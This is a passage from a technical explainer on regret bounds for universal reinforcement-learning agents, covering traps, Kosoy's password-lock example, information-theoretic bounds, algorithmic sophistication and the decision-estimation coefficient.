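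A trap-free prior also has a drawback if the real world contains a trap. Bayesian updating cannot raise a weight of zero, so the agent can never come to believe that the trap exists. It will treat an irreversible action, such as jumping off a cliff, as an experiment with only a temporary loss of reward.

### Programs that stop answering

Hutter's class also contains programs that, after some action, may compute forever without producing the next observation and reward. Since a program need only approximate its probabilities from below, they can add up to less than 1. For example, a program might give probability 0.4 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, and never assign the remaining 0.3.

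Hutter and others interpret this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. AIXI's formula sums rewards only over outcomes that are assigned a probability, so the missing 0.3 contributes nothing, just like a state that gives reward 0 forever. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an environment that stops producing output is therefore as bad for the agent as hell.

This depends on the scale of the rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward does not change which policy is best in an environment that always answers. But the rewards then lie between −1 and 0, while silence still counts as 0, so silence becomes the best possible outcome and an agent that previously avoided death would seek it.

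One alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Another is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling removes death from the model, but in general no program can approximate the rescaled probabilities from below, so the new environments may lie outside Hutter's class.

### Mistakes that take very long to repair

Even a perfect method of removing traps would leave quasi-traps, which are mistakes that can be reversed but lose a lot of reward. The diameter is a maximum over pairs of states, so a single state that is hard to leave can make it very large. Suppose an agent can travel between any two of 99 states within ten steps, but needs a billion steps on average to leave the hundredth. The diameter is then at least a billion, so the bound for UCRL2 is useless for any realistic horizon. If the hundredth state gives no reward,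 the bias span is about as large.

The heaven-and-hell pair can be modified so that the wrong first action stops all rewards only until step t, after which every action gives reward 1. Neither modified environment contains a trap, but the regret at every horizon up to t is the same as in the original pair.

Removing the traps can make the Bayesian regret per step tend to zero, but under a universal prior no computable function can limit how slowly it does so. Suppose a computable function f(T) that tends to zero is proposed as a bound on this regret. For each n, a program can search for a horizon T_n at which f is less than 1/n³ and then generate the pair above with t = T_n. Specifying this pair takes only a fixed program and the number n, which is about 2 · log₂ n bits, so each of the two environments has a weight of at least about 1/n², up to a constant. Together they cause a Bayesian regret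 per step of the same order at the horizon T_n. For large n this exceeds 1/n³, so f is not a valid bound.

To address part of the problem, Kosoy proposes measuring the diameter only over what the agent can influence. Suppose a lamp stands next to a calendar that repeats every thousand years. Each combination of lamp colour and date is a separate state, so the agent may have to wait almost a thousand years to get from one to another. This makes the diameter enormous, even though the calendar never prevents the agent from repairing the lamp. With the lamp as a foreground MDP and the calendar as its background, the diameter of the foreground is still 10.

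The proposal does not help with a quasi-trap that the agent can enter by its own actions. A robot that breaks its arm and has to wait a year for a new one has changed the foreground, and the year counts in full.

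## Why is the bound still weak when there are no traps?

Kosoy pointed out in 2019 that removing every environment with a trap from the universal prior would still leave very weak regret bounds, because the prior contains large families of nearly identical programs. The programs in a family share a short template P, and each has a different fixed string of n bits built into it. For example, the template might describe a lock and the string its combination. Each of the 2ⁿ possible strings makes a separate environment.

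A single member of the family has very little weight, because its program has to contain all n bits. But the family has 2ⁿ members, so the factor 2^(−n) cancels when we add up their weights. Their joint weight is about 2^(−|P|), where |P| is the length of the template, multiplied by a factor for the bits needed to state n. As with the earlier lists of random bits, this factor falls no faster than 1/n². On this estimate, lengthening the string from 30 to 1,000 bits divides the joint weight by about 1,100, but it divides each environment's weight by more than 10^290.

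The best policy for the true environment uses both the template and the string from the first step. The agent may soon recognise the template, but it has to learn the string from experience, which in some environments takes longer than any agent's lifetime.

### The password game

Kosoy's example is a lock with a password of n binary digits. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the state is either "open" or the list of digits typed so far. The rules are as follows:

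- The agent starts with nothing typed, and each action adds its digit to the list.
- After the nth digit, the lock opens if the list equals the password. Otherwise the list is empty again and the agent has to start over.
- While the lock is open, action 0 keeps it open. Action 1 closes it and leaves the list empty.
- Each step that ends with the lock open gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

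This is a communicating MDP without traps. Kosoy gives its diameter as the password length n, which is the time from an empty list to an open lock. The usual definition is the longest time needed to get from any state to any other, which here is 2n − 1. An agent that has typed a wrong first digit must type n − 1 more digits before it can start over, and then n digits to open the lock. The difference does not affect the argument, since both numbers grow in proportion to n.

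With a 30-bit password the diameter is 59, so the agent can repair any mistake in at most 59 steps. Over 10⁸ steps, an agent that knows the password opens the lock at step 30 and collects almost 10⁸ units of reward. An agent that does not know the password can only try one after another. At 30 steps per attempt, it has time for about 3.3 million attempts, which cover 0.31% of the 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) possible passwords.

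The agent thus has a 0.31% chance of opening the lock, and if it succeeds, it does so halfway through on average. Averaged over all passwords, its expected reward is about 155,000 and its regret is about 9.98 · 10⁷. No algorithm can do better, because a failed attempt rules out only one password.

### The bound one might hope for

The complexity K of an environment measures how much there is to learn, and the diameter τ limits how much a mistake can cost. So one might hope for a regret bound of the form

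K^a · τ^b · T^d, with d less than 1,

where a, b and d are fixed exponents and we ignore logarithmic factors. Kosoy calls this a natural expectation and uses the password game to refute it.

In the 30-bit game, K is about 30, leaving out the bits for the rules, which are the same for every password. The simplest candidate, K · τ · √T, is 30 · 59 · 10⁴, or about 1.8 · 10⁷. The true regret is more than five times as large. A constant factor of six would repair the bound here, but the mismatch grows with the length of the password. At the horizon T = 2ⁿ, the agent has time to try only one in every n passwords, and its regret is about (1 − 1/(2n)) · T. The table compares this regret with the simple candidate and with a much more generous one.

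| Password length n | Horizon T = 2ⁿ | Regret / T | K · τ · √T / T | K² · τ² · T^0.9 / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 0.983 | 0.054 | about 390,000 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 0.995 | about 2 · 10⁻¹¹ | about 390,000 |
| 400 | about 3 · 10¹²⁰ | 0.999 | about 2 · 10⁻⁵⁵ | 0.09 |

The generous candidate holds for the shorter passwords but fails at 400 bits, and every other choice of exponents also fails once the password is long enough. Both K and τ grow roughly in proportion to n, which is the logarithm of T, so K^a · τ^b grows only as a power of log T. That is too slow to make up for the missing factor T^(1−d), which is a power of T.

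The password game is consistent with the regret bounds proved for communicating MDPs. The bound for UCRL2 depends on the number of states, which is 2ⁿ here. Kosoy's bound for deterministic MDPs depends on the prediction dimension, which is the length of the longest series of questions in which no answer follows from the earlier ones. In the password game, each question is "Does this string open the lock?" If every answer so far is no, those answers don't determine the next one until only one string is left, so the prediction dimension is 2ⁿ − 1.

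An agent that tries the passwords in order opens the lock after at most n · 2ⁿ steps. A bound with the factor 2^K is therefore possible for this game and is about the right size. At one step per second, n · 2ⁿ steps take about a thousand years for a 30-bit password.

The same difficulty appears in mainstream work on reinforcement learning. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) constructs MDPs in the shape of a binary tree, with two actions and 2^H − 1 states for a horizon of H steps. The number of samples an algorithm needs grows exponentially with H unless one assumes a limit on the total information that can be gained. Researchers had not needed this assumption for contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on something the agent sees before each pull.

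An older example by Hutter doesn't need a sequence of digits. The agent chooses from a huge set of actions, where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. If there are N candidates for the correct action, then for every policy there is an environment in which the first N − 1 actions are wrong. Specifying the correct action takes about log₂ N bits, so the number of errors is about 2^K(μ). Hutter calls a bound of this size vacuous because the agents he is interested in live for far fewer than 2^K(μ) steps. A small set of actions doesn't prevent this problem, since the agent in Kosoy's game chooses between only two actions at a time.

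### Why prediction is so much easier

The same 30 bits cause almost no trouble for an agent that only has to predict them. Suppose a predictor guesses each bit of a program's output before seeing it. The predictor starts with the universal prior, removes every program that has been wrong, and always guesses the bit with the greater remaining weight. Each wrong guess therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after e errors at most 2^(−e) is left. The predictor never removes the true program, which has weight 2^(−K), so e cannot exceed K. For a 30-bit program, the predictor makes at most 30 errors, however long the sequence is.

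This argument covers only deterministic sequences, but Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences that involve chance. The expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each bit, summed over all time, is at most about 0.35 · K(μ), or about 10 when K(μ) = 30. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities in every computable environment.

Hutter derives a bound on the loss that results from acting on these predictions. Let L be the total loss of a predictor that knows μ, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The universal predictor loses at most

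2 · ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 · √(L · ln 2 · K(μ))

more than that. If the informed predictor loses 0.25 per step because of noise, L is 25 million after 10⁸ steps. With K(μ) = 30, the universal predictor's additional loss is then at most about 45,600, which is less than 0.05% of the number of steps.

Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the analysis of AIXI among the unfinished parts of his theory and notes that its convergence results are much weaker than those for prediction. To illustrate the difference, he points out that taking an umbrella does not change the weather, while a wrong treatment may kill the patient. A wrong guess in the password game does no such harm, but the game is still hard because a failed attempt does not reveal which digits were wrong. A predictor, by contrast, sees the correct bit after every guess, even a wrong one.

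The lock would be much easier to open if a light went on after each digit that matches the password. The agent would know all 30 digits after one complete attempt, because a digit that is not 0 must be 1, and it could open the lock on the second attempt.

| Task with 30 unknown bits | What the agent learns from a wrong guess | Expected loss over 10⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the bits one by one | The correct bit | 15 |
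| Open a lock that lights up for each correct digit | All the digits | about 30 |
| Open Kosoy's lock | That one of 2^30 passwords is wrong | about 9.98 · 10⁷ |

The three environments have nearly the same complexity, and the two locks also have nearly the same diameter. So no formula using only K, τ and T can accurately describe the regret of both locks.

The first attempt at Kosoy's lock provides an average of 2.9 · 10⁻⁸ bits of information about the password. Most of that average comes from the tiny chance that the attempt succeeds and reveals all 30 bits. The predictor gains a full bit from each random digit it sees.

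### Bounds for a finite list of environments

If the agent has a finite list of possible environments, it can proceed by elimination. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, study an optimistic agent that does this for deterministic environments:

1. Among all environments on the list that agree with the history so far, it picks the one that promises the highest discounted reward.
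2. It follows the best policy for that environment for as long as the predictions are correct.
3. When a prediction fails, it removes every environment that made the wrong prediction and returns to step 1.

They prove that with N environments the agent's value is within ε of the best possible value from its current situation, except during at most

(N − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ)

steps. The values here are plain discounted sums, so the largest possible value is 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε set to 1% of that maximum, the formula gives about 461 steps for each environment that the agent may have to eliminate.

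The proof is short. If the chosen environment's predictions remain correct for the next 461 steps, the agent receives nearly all the reward that environment predicts. The true environment is also on the list, and the agent chose this one because it predicted at least as much reward. The agent can therefore fall short by more than ε only during the 461 steps before a prediction fails. Each failure removes at least one environment, so there are at most N − 1 failures.

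Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) prove a similar bound for stochastic environments in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*. Histories never repeat in a general environment, so their agent cannot count how often an action leads to a certain state. It looks for two environments on its list that predict very different values for some policy, follows that policy for a while, and compares the reward it receives with both predictions. Over time, it eliminates environments whose predictions are too far off. The number of steps on which the agent is not nearly optimal is at most N/(ε²(1−γ)³), up to logarithmic factors.

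They also state a lower bound of the same size, again up to logarithmic factors, so a general bound has to be linear in N. For infinite lists that no finite number of environments can approximate well, there is in general no finite bound. Sunehag and Hutter object that this agent may explore an option whose value lies between 0 and 0.3 even when another option is certain to give 0.9. Their optimistic agent would ignore the first option.

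Like asymptotic optimality, both results leave out what an agent loses in a trap, which does not matter when there are no traps. The bounds are still weak because there are so many possible environments. There are up to about 2^K programs of length K, so a list long enough to include an environment of complexity K may contain about 2^K candidates. For K = 30 and the discount above, the bound for deterministic environments is about 5 · 10¹¹ bad steps. The same factor of 2^K appears when we divide a bound on Bayesian regret by the prior weight of the true environment.

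### Environments made of laws

Elimination is faster when one observation can refute many environments. Sunehag and Hutter model this using what they call laws. A law uses the history and the next action to predict some or all features of the next observation. An environment consists of laws that never contradict each other and together predict every feature.

Their example is an environment that always shows the same m binary features. There are 2^m such environments, but only 2m laws are needed, because each feature has one law predicting that it is always 0 and another predicting that it is always 1. A failed prediction refutes a law and every environment that contains it. Their improved bound replaces N − 1 with the total number of laws minus the smallest number of laws that make up a complete environment. For m = 30, that is 60 − 30 = 30. With the same discount and accuracy, the limit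 on bad steps falls from about 5 · 10¹¹ to about 13,800.

Sunehag and Hutter conclude that a useful class should have exponentially more environments than laws. MDPs have a similar advantage, since an agent that learns where one action leads can rule out all MDPs in which that action leads elsewhere.

Laws cannot help with the password game. For each password p, some law of its environment has to predict that typing p opens the lock. That law is false in every environment with a different password, so the class needs at least 2ⁿ laws, one for each environment. This argument is not in the paper.

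### The price of information

Information theory also gives some reason to hope for a bound in terms of K. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling in bandits by a formula that contains H, the entropy of the best arm. H is the average information needed to identify that arm, and it is small if some arms are much more likely than others to be the best.

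Their bound also contains what they call the information ratio,

Γ = (expected regret in this step)² / (expected information gained in this step about the best arm).

According to *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), this ratio is roughly the cost of each bit of information about the best arm. If Γ never exceeds some number G, the Bayesian regret after T steps is at most

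√(G · H · T).

By the definition, the regret in a step is the square root of the product of Γ and the information gained in that step. The agent can gain at most H in total, and the sum of the square roots is largest if it gains the same amount, H/T, at every step. The total regret is therefore at most T · √(G · H/T) = √(G · H · T).

The size of G depends on how much the agent learns about the other arms by pulling one. If the agent sees after each step what reward every arm would have given, G is a constant that does not depend on the number of arms. If the mean reward of each arm is a linear function of d known features, G is at most d/2. In the worst case, where pulling one arm teaches the agent nothing about the others, Russo and Van Roy can only show that G is at most half the number of arms.

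Two bandits each have 2^30 arms, all equally likely to be the best. The entropy H is 30 bits in both, or 20.8 nats, the unit the formula uses. In the first bandit, the rewards depend linearly on ten features, so G is at most 5. Over 10⁸ steps the regret is at most √(5 · 20.8 · 10⁸), or about 102,000. That is about 0.1% of the number of steps, even though the agent can try fewer than a tenth of the arms in that time.

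The second bandit is Hutter's example, in which one arm always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. It is also the password game if we count each complete attempt as one pull. In the first step, the expected regret is almost 1 and the expected information is about 2 · 10⁻⁸ natural units, so Γ is about 4.9 · 10⁷. Γ is smaller in later steps because fewer arms remain. With the first-step value, the bound is √(4.9 · 10⁷ · 20.8 · 10⁸), or about 3.2 · 10⁸, which is more than T, so the bound is vacuous. It drops below T only when T exceeds G · H, which is about a billion, roughly the number of arms.

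The entropy is small in both bandits, but in the second one the agent incurs extremely high regret for each bit it learns. A bound that contains only K or H does not account for this regret per bit, so the square root of the entropy in Russo and Van Roy's theorem does not carry over to a general bound of the kind Kosoy considered.

Even when the entropy is large, an agent may not need all of the information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points out that a "blurry" version of the unknown parameter can be enough for low regret, because similar parameters have similar best actions. For example, an agent aiming at a target does well if it knows the direction to within a degree. A blurry version doesn't help an agent that has to guess a password, because a string with 29 correct digits out of 30 earns the same reward as one with none.

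### A prior with infinite entropy

The lists of random bits have already shown that a universal prior has infinite entropy. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves this for every universal probability over strings, including weights proportional to 2^(−K). His proof does not count lists of bits but uses the fact that a universal probability dominates all its competitors:

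1. Suppose that the entropy is finite. Then the sum of K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) over all strings s is also finite. Call it d.
2. Give each string the new weight K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) / d. These weights sum to 1, and a program can approximate them from below, at least for all but finitely many strings.
3. As Bédard also shows, the weights 2^(−K(s)) are at least as large as any weights of this kind, up to a constant factor c.
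4. It follows that K(s)/d is at most c for all but finitely many strings. But K(s) has no upper limit, so the entropy cannot be finite.

The proof still works if we replace K(s) in the sum with a computable function of K(s) that grows far more slowly but has no upper limit. It also works for any infinite set of strings that a program can list, such as the passwords of all lengths.

For a bandit with finitely many arms, a prior over environments with infinite entropy would not be a problem, because the entropy in Russo and Van Roy's bound is that of the best arm, which is at most the logarithm of the number of arms. But for an agent in a general environment, each arm corresponds to a policy for the agent's whole life. The number of policies is finite at any given horizon but increases with the horizon, and the entropy of the best policy grows without limit.

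Tadaki's theorem also shows that a good regret bound for each environment need not give a good bound on the average regret. Suppose some agent had regret of at most √(K(μ) · T) in every environment, which the password game shows is impossible. The average of √K(μ) under the universal prior is infinite, so the average of these bounds would be infinite at every horizon. The Bayesian regret would still be finite, since regret can't exceed T, but we would need another way to find its rate.

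### No computable rate

Even if we exclude quasi-traps as well as traps, no computable function tending to zero bounds the Bayesian regret per step. The earlier proof used quasi-traps, but the same result follows from password games, where every mistake is quick to repair. The argument below is derived from standard facts about K and is not a theorem from one of the papers above.

A program for a game with a password of length n can consist of the shortest program for the number n, the n digits of the password and a fixed number c of bits for the rules. Each such game therefore has a weight of at least 2^(−K(n) − n − c). There are 2ⁿ of them, so their joint weight is at least 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(n)).

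At the horizon T = 2ⁿ, the average regret over these games is nearly T, and for all but the shortest passwords it is at least T/2. The other environments contribute zero or more. For every policy π, therefore,

BReg(π, 2ⁿ) / 2ⁿ ≥ ½ · 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(n)).

Now suppose that a computable function r(T) tends to zero and is an upper bound on the Bayesian regret per step. If we insert r(2ⁿ) on the left and take logarithms, we get

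K(n) ≥ log₂(1/r(2ⁿ)) − c − 1.

The right-hand side would thus be a computable lower bound on K(n) that grows without limit as n increases.

No such lower bound exists. If one did, a program could take any number k and search for the first n at which the bound exceeds k. This n would have complexity greater than k. But the program needs only k and a fixed set of instructions, which together take about 2 · log₂ k bits plus a constant. For large k that is less than k, a contradiction.

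This is a version of Berry's paradox, which Bédard retells with syllables in place of bits. The phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" has only nineteen syllables, yet it describes a number that, by definition, needs more than twenty. Replacing English phrases with programs turns this contradiction into a proof.

Convergence can be very slow. For example, n = 10^100 has a very short description. If 40 bits are enough, the Bayesian regret per step is still at least 2^(−41−c) at the horizon 2^(10^100). Some vastly larger numbers have descriptions of similar length, and each gives a similar lower bound at an even longer horizon.

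The agent can still learn despite this result. In each password game, an agent that tries every password eventually opens the lock, and its regret per step then tends to zero.

There is no computable rate without the lock either. In the earlier example of guessing coin tosses, the regret was T/2 when each possible sequence was a separate hypothesis. The regret is also T/2 at the horizon T = n for environments that contain a list of n random bits, even if the agent sees the correct bit after each guess. All lists of length n together again have weight at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), so the same argument rules out a computable rate for pure prediction.

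This is consistent with the bound of K errors for a predictor, which holds in each separate environment. The prior contains lists of every length, and at any horizon some of its weight is on lists that the agent has not finished reading. In each of these, the agent loses only because it is compared with a policy that was given the list of coin tosses in advance. Kosoy treats all the lists as one hypothesis, so that the comparison policy can depend on their shared template but not on the particular list.

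## Can regret be redefined so that the bound says more?

Kosoy's fairer rival knows the rules of the lock but not the password. Defining such a rival for every computable environment requires a general way to separate rules from passwords. In 2019 Kosoy took one from algorithmic statistics, a branch of Kolmogorov complexity theory.

### Structure and noise in a string

Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of planetary observations, which can be described by stating the law of gravity, which is the structure, and then listing the measurement errors, which are noise. In general, a two-part description of a string x consists of a program p and data y such that p prints x when given y as input. In the late 1980s, Moshe Koppel introduced the term sophistication for the size of "that part of the description which describes the string's structure" (quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?*,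 2023).

Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, give a precise definition. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program p that meets three conditions:

- p produces an output for every possible input.
- For some data y, p prints x.
- The total length |p| + |y| is at most K(x) + c, where c is a small number of spare bits.

The limit on total length prevents p from leaving regularities in the data. A program that merely copies its input is very short, but it needs the whole of x as data, which is too long if x can be compressed. Three strings show how the definition works:

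- A record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits. The copying program meets the limit here, so the sophistication is only a few bits. A random object is maximally complex but has no structure, as a passage quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) puts it.
- A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Since p can't be longer than K(x) + c, the sophistication is small too.
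- Take a string that describes Kosoy's lock with a 1,000-bit password, and suppose that the rules need 300 bits. Then K(x) is about 1,300. With the rules as p and the password as y, the sophistication is at most about 300.

Vitányi shows that the definition would be useless if p were not required to always produce an output. Without that condition, a universal machine could serve as p, with the shortest program for x as its data, and every string would have a sophistication of about zero. The condition excludes the universal machine because it runs forever on some inputs.

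*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) uses a closely related definition, in which a finite set S containing x replaces the program. The limit becomes K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c. For the lock, S would be the set of all 2^1000 locks with the same rules, and picking one of them takes 1,000 bits.

### Grouping environments by their structure

Kosoy calls the shortest such program p the sophisticated core of an environment. She proposes merging all environments that share a core into one hypothesis and measuring Bayesian regret for these merged hypotheses. Most locks with passwords of a given length then form a single hypothesis. The exceptions are locks whose passwords a short program can print, such as 000…0.

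As in the earlier examples of merging, the agent's behaviour stays the same and only the benchmark changes. In 2023 Kosoy described the change using two kinds of uncertainty: epistemic uncertainty, which the agent should remove by learning, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance that the agent only has to allow for in its plans. Bayesian regret treats uncertainty about which hypothesis is true as epistemic and the randomness within each hypothesis as aleatoric. If each program is its own hypothesis, uncertainty about the password counts as epistemic. Kosoy argues that it should count as aleatoric, because the password is random information that the agent can find only by brute force.

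In the 30-bit game with 10⁸ steps, a rival that knows only the rules earns about 155,000 on average. Under the new measure, the agent's regret is therefore at most 155,000, instead of 9.98 · 10⁷. The measure still penalises an agent that gives up. Over 10¹² steps, the rival needs about 1.6 · 10¹⁰ steps on average to find the password and then collects about 98% of the possible reward. An agent that types only zeros has a regret nearly as large as the rival's reward.

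However, the grouping can also hide traps. The two environments of the heaven-and-hell pair differ only in one stored letter. If the core leaves this letter to the data, both environments belong to one hypothesis, and the rival must also act without knowing the letter. With equal weights, every policy then has zero regret on the pair, including one that leads to hell. Regret would still count traps that depend on differences in the environments' rules, but low regret would no longer show that the agent had avoided traps.

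### The conjectured bounds

Kosoy also hopes for a bound in each single environment. Let K be the complexity of an MDP, including the rules that translate the agent's observations and actions into the MDP's states and actions, and let P be its sophistication. Then K + c − P measures the random part, and the bound would have the form

P^α · 2^(η(K + c − P)) · τ^β · T^δ, with δ less than 1,

where α, η, β and δ are constants and we ignore logarithmic factors. This is a conjecture. The bound is polynomial in the structure and exponential only in the random part. If 30 of 1,000 bits are random and η is 1/2, the exponential factor is about 2^15, or 33,000, apart from the spare bits. If all 1,000 bits counted, it would be 2^500, or about 3 · 10^150.

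The password game, which refuted the simpler bound, is a natural test for the new formula. At the horizon T = 2ⁿ, the regret is almost 2ⁿ. If the core consists of the rules, the random part is about n + c, while P and τ contribute only powers of n. The exponents therefore have to satisfy η + δ ≥ 1. The choice η = δ = 1/2 works. An agent that tries all passwords in turn loses at most T and also at most n · 2ⁿ, and the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product:

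regret ≤ √(n · 2ⁿ · T).

So the game does not refute the conjecture, but this is weak support because the formula's exponential factor is already large enough to cover an exhaustive search. The lock that lights up for each correct digit is a harder test. It has nearly the same K, P and τ as the ordinary lock, so the formula gives nearly the same bound for both. That bound may hold for the lock with lights, but it is far too high, as it would be wherever random bits are easy to learn.

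Kosoy's other conjecture concerns an average. Take a computable probability distribution ξ over a family of MDPs with diameter at most τ, and let D be some measure of the family's dimension. She expects an average regret of at most

P^α · 2^(η(K + c − P)) · τ^β · D^κ · T^δ,

where κ is another constant and K and P now refer to ξ. If ξ makes all passwords of length n equally likely, it has almost no random part, because a short program can describe it. But the average regret at T = 2ⁿ is still almost T, so D has to grow exponentially with n. Kosoy's prediction dimension does: it is 2ⁿ − 1 for the ordinary lock. For the lock with lights it is only about n, because one question per digit settles everything.

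The averaged version can therefore distinguish the two locks if D is a suitable dimension. Kosoy leaves open which dimension to use. If true, the conjecture would also cover MDPs whose transition probabilities no program can compute, as long as they belong to a family that has a computable distribution.

### How many spare bits?

The grouping and both conjectures depend on c. Antunes and Lance Fortnow suspected that a small change in c could drastically change a string's sophistication, and Antunes and colleagues later confirmed this. For infinitely many strings, increasing c by an amount of order log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. In such a string of a million bits, at least 750,000 bits would move from structure to noise.

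These strings come from a special construction, but c matters for ordinary environments too. The following argument is derived from the definition and is not a published objection to Kosoy's proposal. Let p₀ be a program that runs its input as a program, with a time limit of, say, 2^(2^m) steps for an input of m bits. If the input program hasn't finished by then, p₀ stops and outputs the empty string. Since p₀ always produces an output, the definition allows it. Given the shortest program for x, p₀ prints x unless that program exceeds the time limit. The combined length of p₀ and its input is K(x) + |p₀|. So if c is at least |p₀|, the sophistication of such an x is at most |p₀|, however elaborate the environment's rules are.

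Suppose that p₀ has 100 bits and that no shorter program will do. For the lock with 300 bits of rules and a 1,000-bit password, the split is then as follows:

| Spare bits c | Core | Sophistication P | Random part K + c − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the rules of the lock | 300 | 1,010 |
| 100 | the interpreter p₀ | 100 | 1,300 |

With c = 10, the groups are the ones Kosoy wants. With c = 100, the rules count as noise, and the lock shares its core with many unrelated environments. The rival knows little more than that some program computes the environment within the time limit, which the agent also assumes from the start. The agent's grouped regret is therefore close to zero, just as it is exactly zero when all hypotheses are merged. The conjectured bound for a single environment gets worse, because nearly the whole program is now in the exponent.

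A theorem by Antunes and colleagues suggests that this is a general feature of sophistication. Up to logarithmic terms, the sophistication of x equals the length of the shortest program that runs at least as long as some near-shortest program for x. A string can therefore have high sophistication only if it takes enormously long to compute from any short description, as does the record of which programs up to a certain length halt. The rules of a game that a computer can easily simulate don't take that long to compute, so they can't have high sophistication.

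Kosoy notes that the choice of c may need care and suggests c = log K(x). For K = 1,300 that is about 10 bits, too few for the interpreter, and the spare bits contribute only a factor of 2^(ηc) = K^η to the bound. Her choice therefore works at moderate complexity, but it fails once K exceeds 2^100, because c then exceeds 100 bits and has room for the interpreter. On a universal machine with a built-in timed interpreter, p₀ might need only a few bits, and the grouping would fail at a much smaller K.

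*m-sophistication* (2010) explains that Antunes and Fortnow introduced coarse sophistication because ordinary sophistication is unstable. Coarse sophistication is the smallest value of P + c, where c acts as a penalty. For the lock, the interpreter wins with 100 + 100 = 200, while the rules score about 300. If each spare bit counted three times, the interpreter would score 400 and the rules would win. Antunes and colleagues mention the same kind of objection, that slightly changing the weight of the penalty can change the result drastically. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) proposes a definition without a parameter, but Bloem and colleagues argue in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that many existing definitions are unsound and that an objective measure may be impossible.

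Sophistication is also uncomputable, which Vitányi proves with an argument like Berry's paradox. He also cites the stronger result that, even given x and K(x), no algorithm can always approximate the sophistication to within |x|/(10 · log₂|x|), which is about 5,000 bits for a string of a million bits. *m-sophistication* proves that coarse sophistication cannot be approximated from above or below either, even with a very large error. The agent doesn't need these numbers, because the grouping does not affect its behaviour. But someone who wanted to apply the bound to a particular environment would have no general way to find P.

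### Learning less than the whole environment

Instead of giving the rival less information, one can give the agent a more modest goal. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* suggests that an agent with limited time should look for an action that is good enough. Suppose there are infinitely many buttons, each with a fixed reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that insists on the best button never stops searching. An agent that settles for the first button above some threshold does well. Its average regret over a million steps, compared with a reward of 1 per step, is roughly as follows:

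| Threshold | Loss while searching | Loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 50 | 5,050 |

More generally, let the agent aim at a target that loses at most ε per step compared with the best policy, and let I be the information needed to identify the target. The argument behind Russo and Van Roy's bound then gives a regret of at most

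ε · T + √(G · I · T),

where G now limits the price of information about the target. The entropy of the whole environment no longer appears, which is useful when that entropy is infinite.

Under a universal prior, a target with finite I exists for every ε. The agent can ignore all but finitely many environments, leaving out a total weight of at most ε. It then loses at most ε per step on average, and I is at most the logarithm of the number of environments that remain. But that number grows faster than any computable function of 1/ε. This is again due to the lists of random bits, because the total weight of all lists longer than n falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

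Like the blurry versions of a parameter, this doesn't help with the password game, where earning even half of the reward requires the complete password.

### Assuming that random behaviour reaches every state

A different approach is to exclude environments like the password game. Ronca and De Giacomo study regular decision processes, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history, but only through a finite-state machine that the agent doesn't know. The 30-bit lock needs only 60 states: one for the open lock, and the rest to record how many digits the agent has typed and whether they have all been correct. A small number of states therefore doesn't make learning easy.

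Ronca and De Giacomo assume that an agent acting uniformly at random reaches every state with high probability. This assumption rules out the 30-bit lock, since a random attempt opens it with probability only 2^(−30). Kosoy considers the condition clearly too narrow but an interesting starting point.

The lock with lights shows how narrow the condition is. Random typing opens this lock just as rarely, but an agent that watches the lights can open it on the second attempt. The condition measures how hard it is to reach a state without learning anything on the way. It also applies only to environments that a finite-state machine can describe, which excludes many in the universal prior, such as the prime-number lamp.

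### The decision-estimation coefficient

Dylan Foster and colleagues have developed the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures more directly what an agent must give up for information. Its definition uses a class of models, each of which gives the probabilities of the outcomes of every action, and the agent's current belief, which predicts outcomes in the same way. The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions, and an opponent then chooses a model from among those in the class whose predictions for these actions are close to the belief's. The coefficient is the expected regret in the chosen model when both sides play as well as possible.

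Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the formula

dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of [best expected reward in M − expected reward of p in M],

where p is the distribution over actions and M has to satisfy the condition that its average squared Hellinger distance from the belief is at most ε². The Hellinger distance is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that have no outcome in common. A model far from the belief does not count, because the agent's actions will soon reveal whether it is true.

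The password game is an example, with each complete attempt as one action. Let N = 2^30 be the number of passwords, and let the current belief be that nothing opens the lock. An agent that picks a password uniformly at random finds the right one with probability 1/N, so the average squared distance between the belief and each of the N models is also 1/N. As long as ε² is at least 1/N, the opponent may choose any of these models, and the agent's expected regret is 1 − 1/N. Any other distribution gives some password a probability below 1/N, so it does no better. The coefficient is therefore almost 1 until ε² drops below 2^(−30).

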